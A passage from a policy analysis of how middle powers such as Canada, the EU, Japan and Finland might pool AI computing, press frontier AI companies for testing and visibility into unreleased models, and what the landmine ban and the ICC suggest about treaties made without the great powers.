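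### Pooling resources to keep a choice

The Brookings plan uses the same supply chains for a more modest purpose. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, computing power, testing and some data, but each country would decide how to use the results. They would not use their lithography machines or memory chips as weapons, because that would invite a confrontation they should avoid. They would still buy American and Chinese AI, but would have an alternative if access became difficult.

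Under such a scheme, a hospital that relied on one of the Anthropic models suspended in June could have switched to a shared model, though perhaps a less capable one. But that model would still run mostly on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The United States could stop further deliveries but would find it harder to switch off chips Japan already had, so even a system that partly depends on the United States gives some protection.

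A country would get rights to shared computing and inventions that corresponded to the money, energy, data or purchases it provided. Large allocations would need a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate or block them. Brookings contrasts two European projects, Airbus in aircraft and Gaia-X in cloud computing. Airbus had a company, money and customers with binding orders, while Gaia-X spent years on standards without producing a competitor to the American companies. A new coalition would resemble Gaia-X unless governments promised to buy what it made.

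The gap in spending is very large.

| Spender | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, capital spending expected in 2026 | More than $700 billion, much of it for AI |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | About $286 billion |
| Reported Chinese private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion, excluding much state money |
| EU plan for up to seven AI "gigafactories" | About $35 billion over several years, a third of it public |
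| Canada's public AI supercomputer programme | C$890 million |

Five American companies will spend about twenty times as much in one year as the EU hopes to raise for its gigafactories over several years. Brookings estimates that a serious joint effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Its best idea for closing the gap is public purchasing. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, so committing 1 percent of that to the effort would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money offered for the gigafactories. World trade rules limit such preferential purchasing, though they make exceptions for security.

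Others think middle powers should have narrower aims. Liu favours small groups of trusted countries that each make a different part of a product. French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies already divide the production of optical components in AI chips this way. The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends four approaches, including specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with a great power. The United Arab Emirates aligned with the United States and used its capital and energy to negotiate access to advanced models, but few middle powers have that much to offer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* suggests that AI sovereignty may be no more than "a pipe dream" if developing models continues to require so much money and energy.

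### From Davos to Montreal

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, is the politician most associated with this approach. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, he called on middle powers to build coalitions issue by issue, with partners that have enough in common to act together. William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, has taken up the idea and adds that middle powers should reform existing institutions and build up their own power (Hague 2026).

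Before Canada and the EU met in Montreal on 29 and 30 October, a group of Canadian foreign policy experts urged them to outline a Middle Power Charter, a statement of common principles modelled on the Atlantic Charter of 1941. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) proposes adding an "AI Alliance for Middle Powers" with shared computing, research and technical standards. Members would license and inspect the most powerful systems. Tapscott admits that members "cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop", but hopes their economic weight would help them win wider agreements.

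Leaders at the Canada-EU summit launched an "Alliance for the Future" covering trade, energy, security and digital technology, but no charter appears to have come out of the meeting. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026), Canada joined Europe's network of public supercomputers, and its researchers and businesses can apply to use JUPITER, one of the most powerful in the world. The two sides also concluded a digital trade agreement and took first steps towards a new transatlantic data cable. According to Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026), Canada is to become the EU's first "associate member", a status the two sides plan to define by their 2027 summit.

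During the summit, Canada also announced that it was taking a stake in Cohere, a Toronto AI company that is effectively taking over Germany's Aleph Alpha. McLauchlan reports that officials were considering an AI regulatory body. These results give Canada and Europe more computing power and a somewhat stronger company, but do not limit what anyone may build.

Britain has moved more cautiously. It renewed an AI security partnership with Canada on 13 October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). A week or so later, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged it to help other middle powers cooperate. Britain can offer its AI Security Institute, which tested Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring and attracted interest from many other countries.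 But technology minister Liz Kendall insisted that working with other middle powers should not be seen as weakening Britain's close relationship with the United States, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

The United States may object to even the milder version. In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries behind a June joint statement on AI, but could not establish whether the department had sent it. According to Brookings, the draft treats membership of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft is probably aimed at China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but the wording could also cover a project by Europe, Japan and South Korea, all of which belong to Pax Silica.

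### Seeing inside the companies

Middle powers have made more progress on common safety demands. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the September declaration led by Finland and Norway, calls for companies to face mandatory testing before release and for states to report serious incidents to one another. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Its first signatories included Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which also signed the agreement founding China's organisation, so the call has some appeal beyond America's allies.

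By late October, 29 countries and the European Commission had backed it. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello 2026) argues that governments cannot respond to a threshold they have not defined, or do not know a company has crossed. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or never release them at all. As the next step, the paper therefore proposes that Canada and the EU jointly demand visibility into unreleased models. American companies could refuse, but they would be refusing governments that regulate some of their largest foreign markets.

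On 9 November, some companies made promises directly to a group of middle-power governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others. The signatories agreed to develop a common testing framework and publish non-sensitive results. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks enforcement power. Middle powers can thus get promises from American companies without the American government's involvement, though for now these promises are no firmer than those companies made in Seoul in 2024.

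### The landmine ban and the International Criminal Court

Middle powers have made important treaties without the great powers before. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa the next year to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and 122 did so in December 1997. In July 1998, 120 states voted for the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC) to try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. China, Russia and the United States are not parties to either treaty.

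The landmine ban seems to have influenced the United States somewhat. American forces have hardly used such mines since 1991, and in 2014 President Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula, which brought the country closer to a treaty it had not joined. The ban also made landmines disreputable and nearly ended the open trade in them, and its members destroyed more than 55 million. But the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, four years before Axworthy's invitation, so the treaty can at most have reinforced a change already under way. President Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020. President Biden restored them in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022.

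The ICC's record with the great powers is also mixed. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to use force to free Americans held by the court. Washington then persuaded about 100 governments, one by one, to promise not to hand Americans over, and cut aid to some that refused. This campaign is the strongest historical evidence that the United States could break up a coalition against superintelligence in the same way. American hostility later softened. The United States let the Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the court in 2005, and in 2011 China, Russia and the United States all voted to refer Libya.

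Countries find it much easier to use the court against other countries' leaders than to accept its authority over their own. After the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, he stayed away from a summit in South Africa, which would have been obliged to arrest him. But he visited Mongolia, another member, in 2024 without being arrested, and the war in Ukraine continued. The United States has again imposed sanctions over the court's work, and Canada and the European Union (2026) said in Montreal that they "deeply regret" the sanctions. The warrant restricted where Putin could travel, but it does not seem to have changed how any great power fights.

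Landmines were also easier to give up than advanced AI would be. They had limited value to the American military, and anyone could photograph their victims. A great power may regard superintelligence as the most valuable technology it could own, and a training run in a closed data centre produces no pictures that others could use to shame that power.

Members can also leave an agreement when a great power stays out of it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine ban between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia and wanted mines to defend their borders. Middle powers that had given up American AI would be similarly tempted if a rival kept using it.
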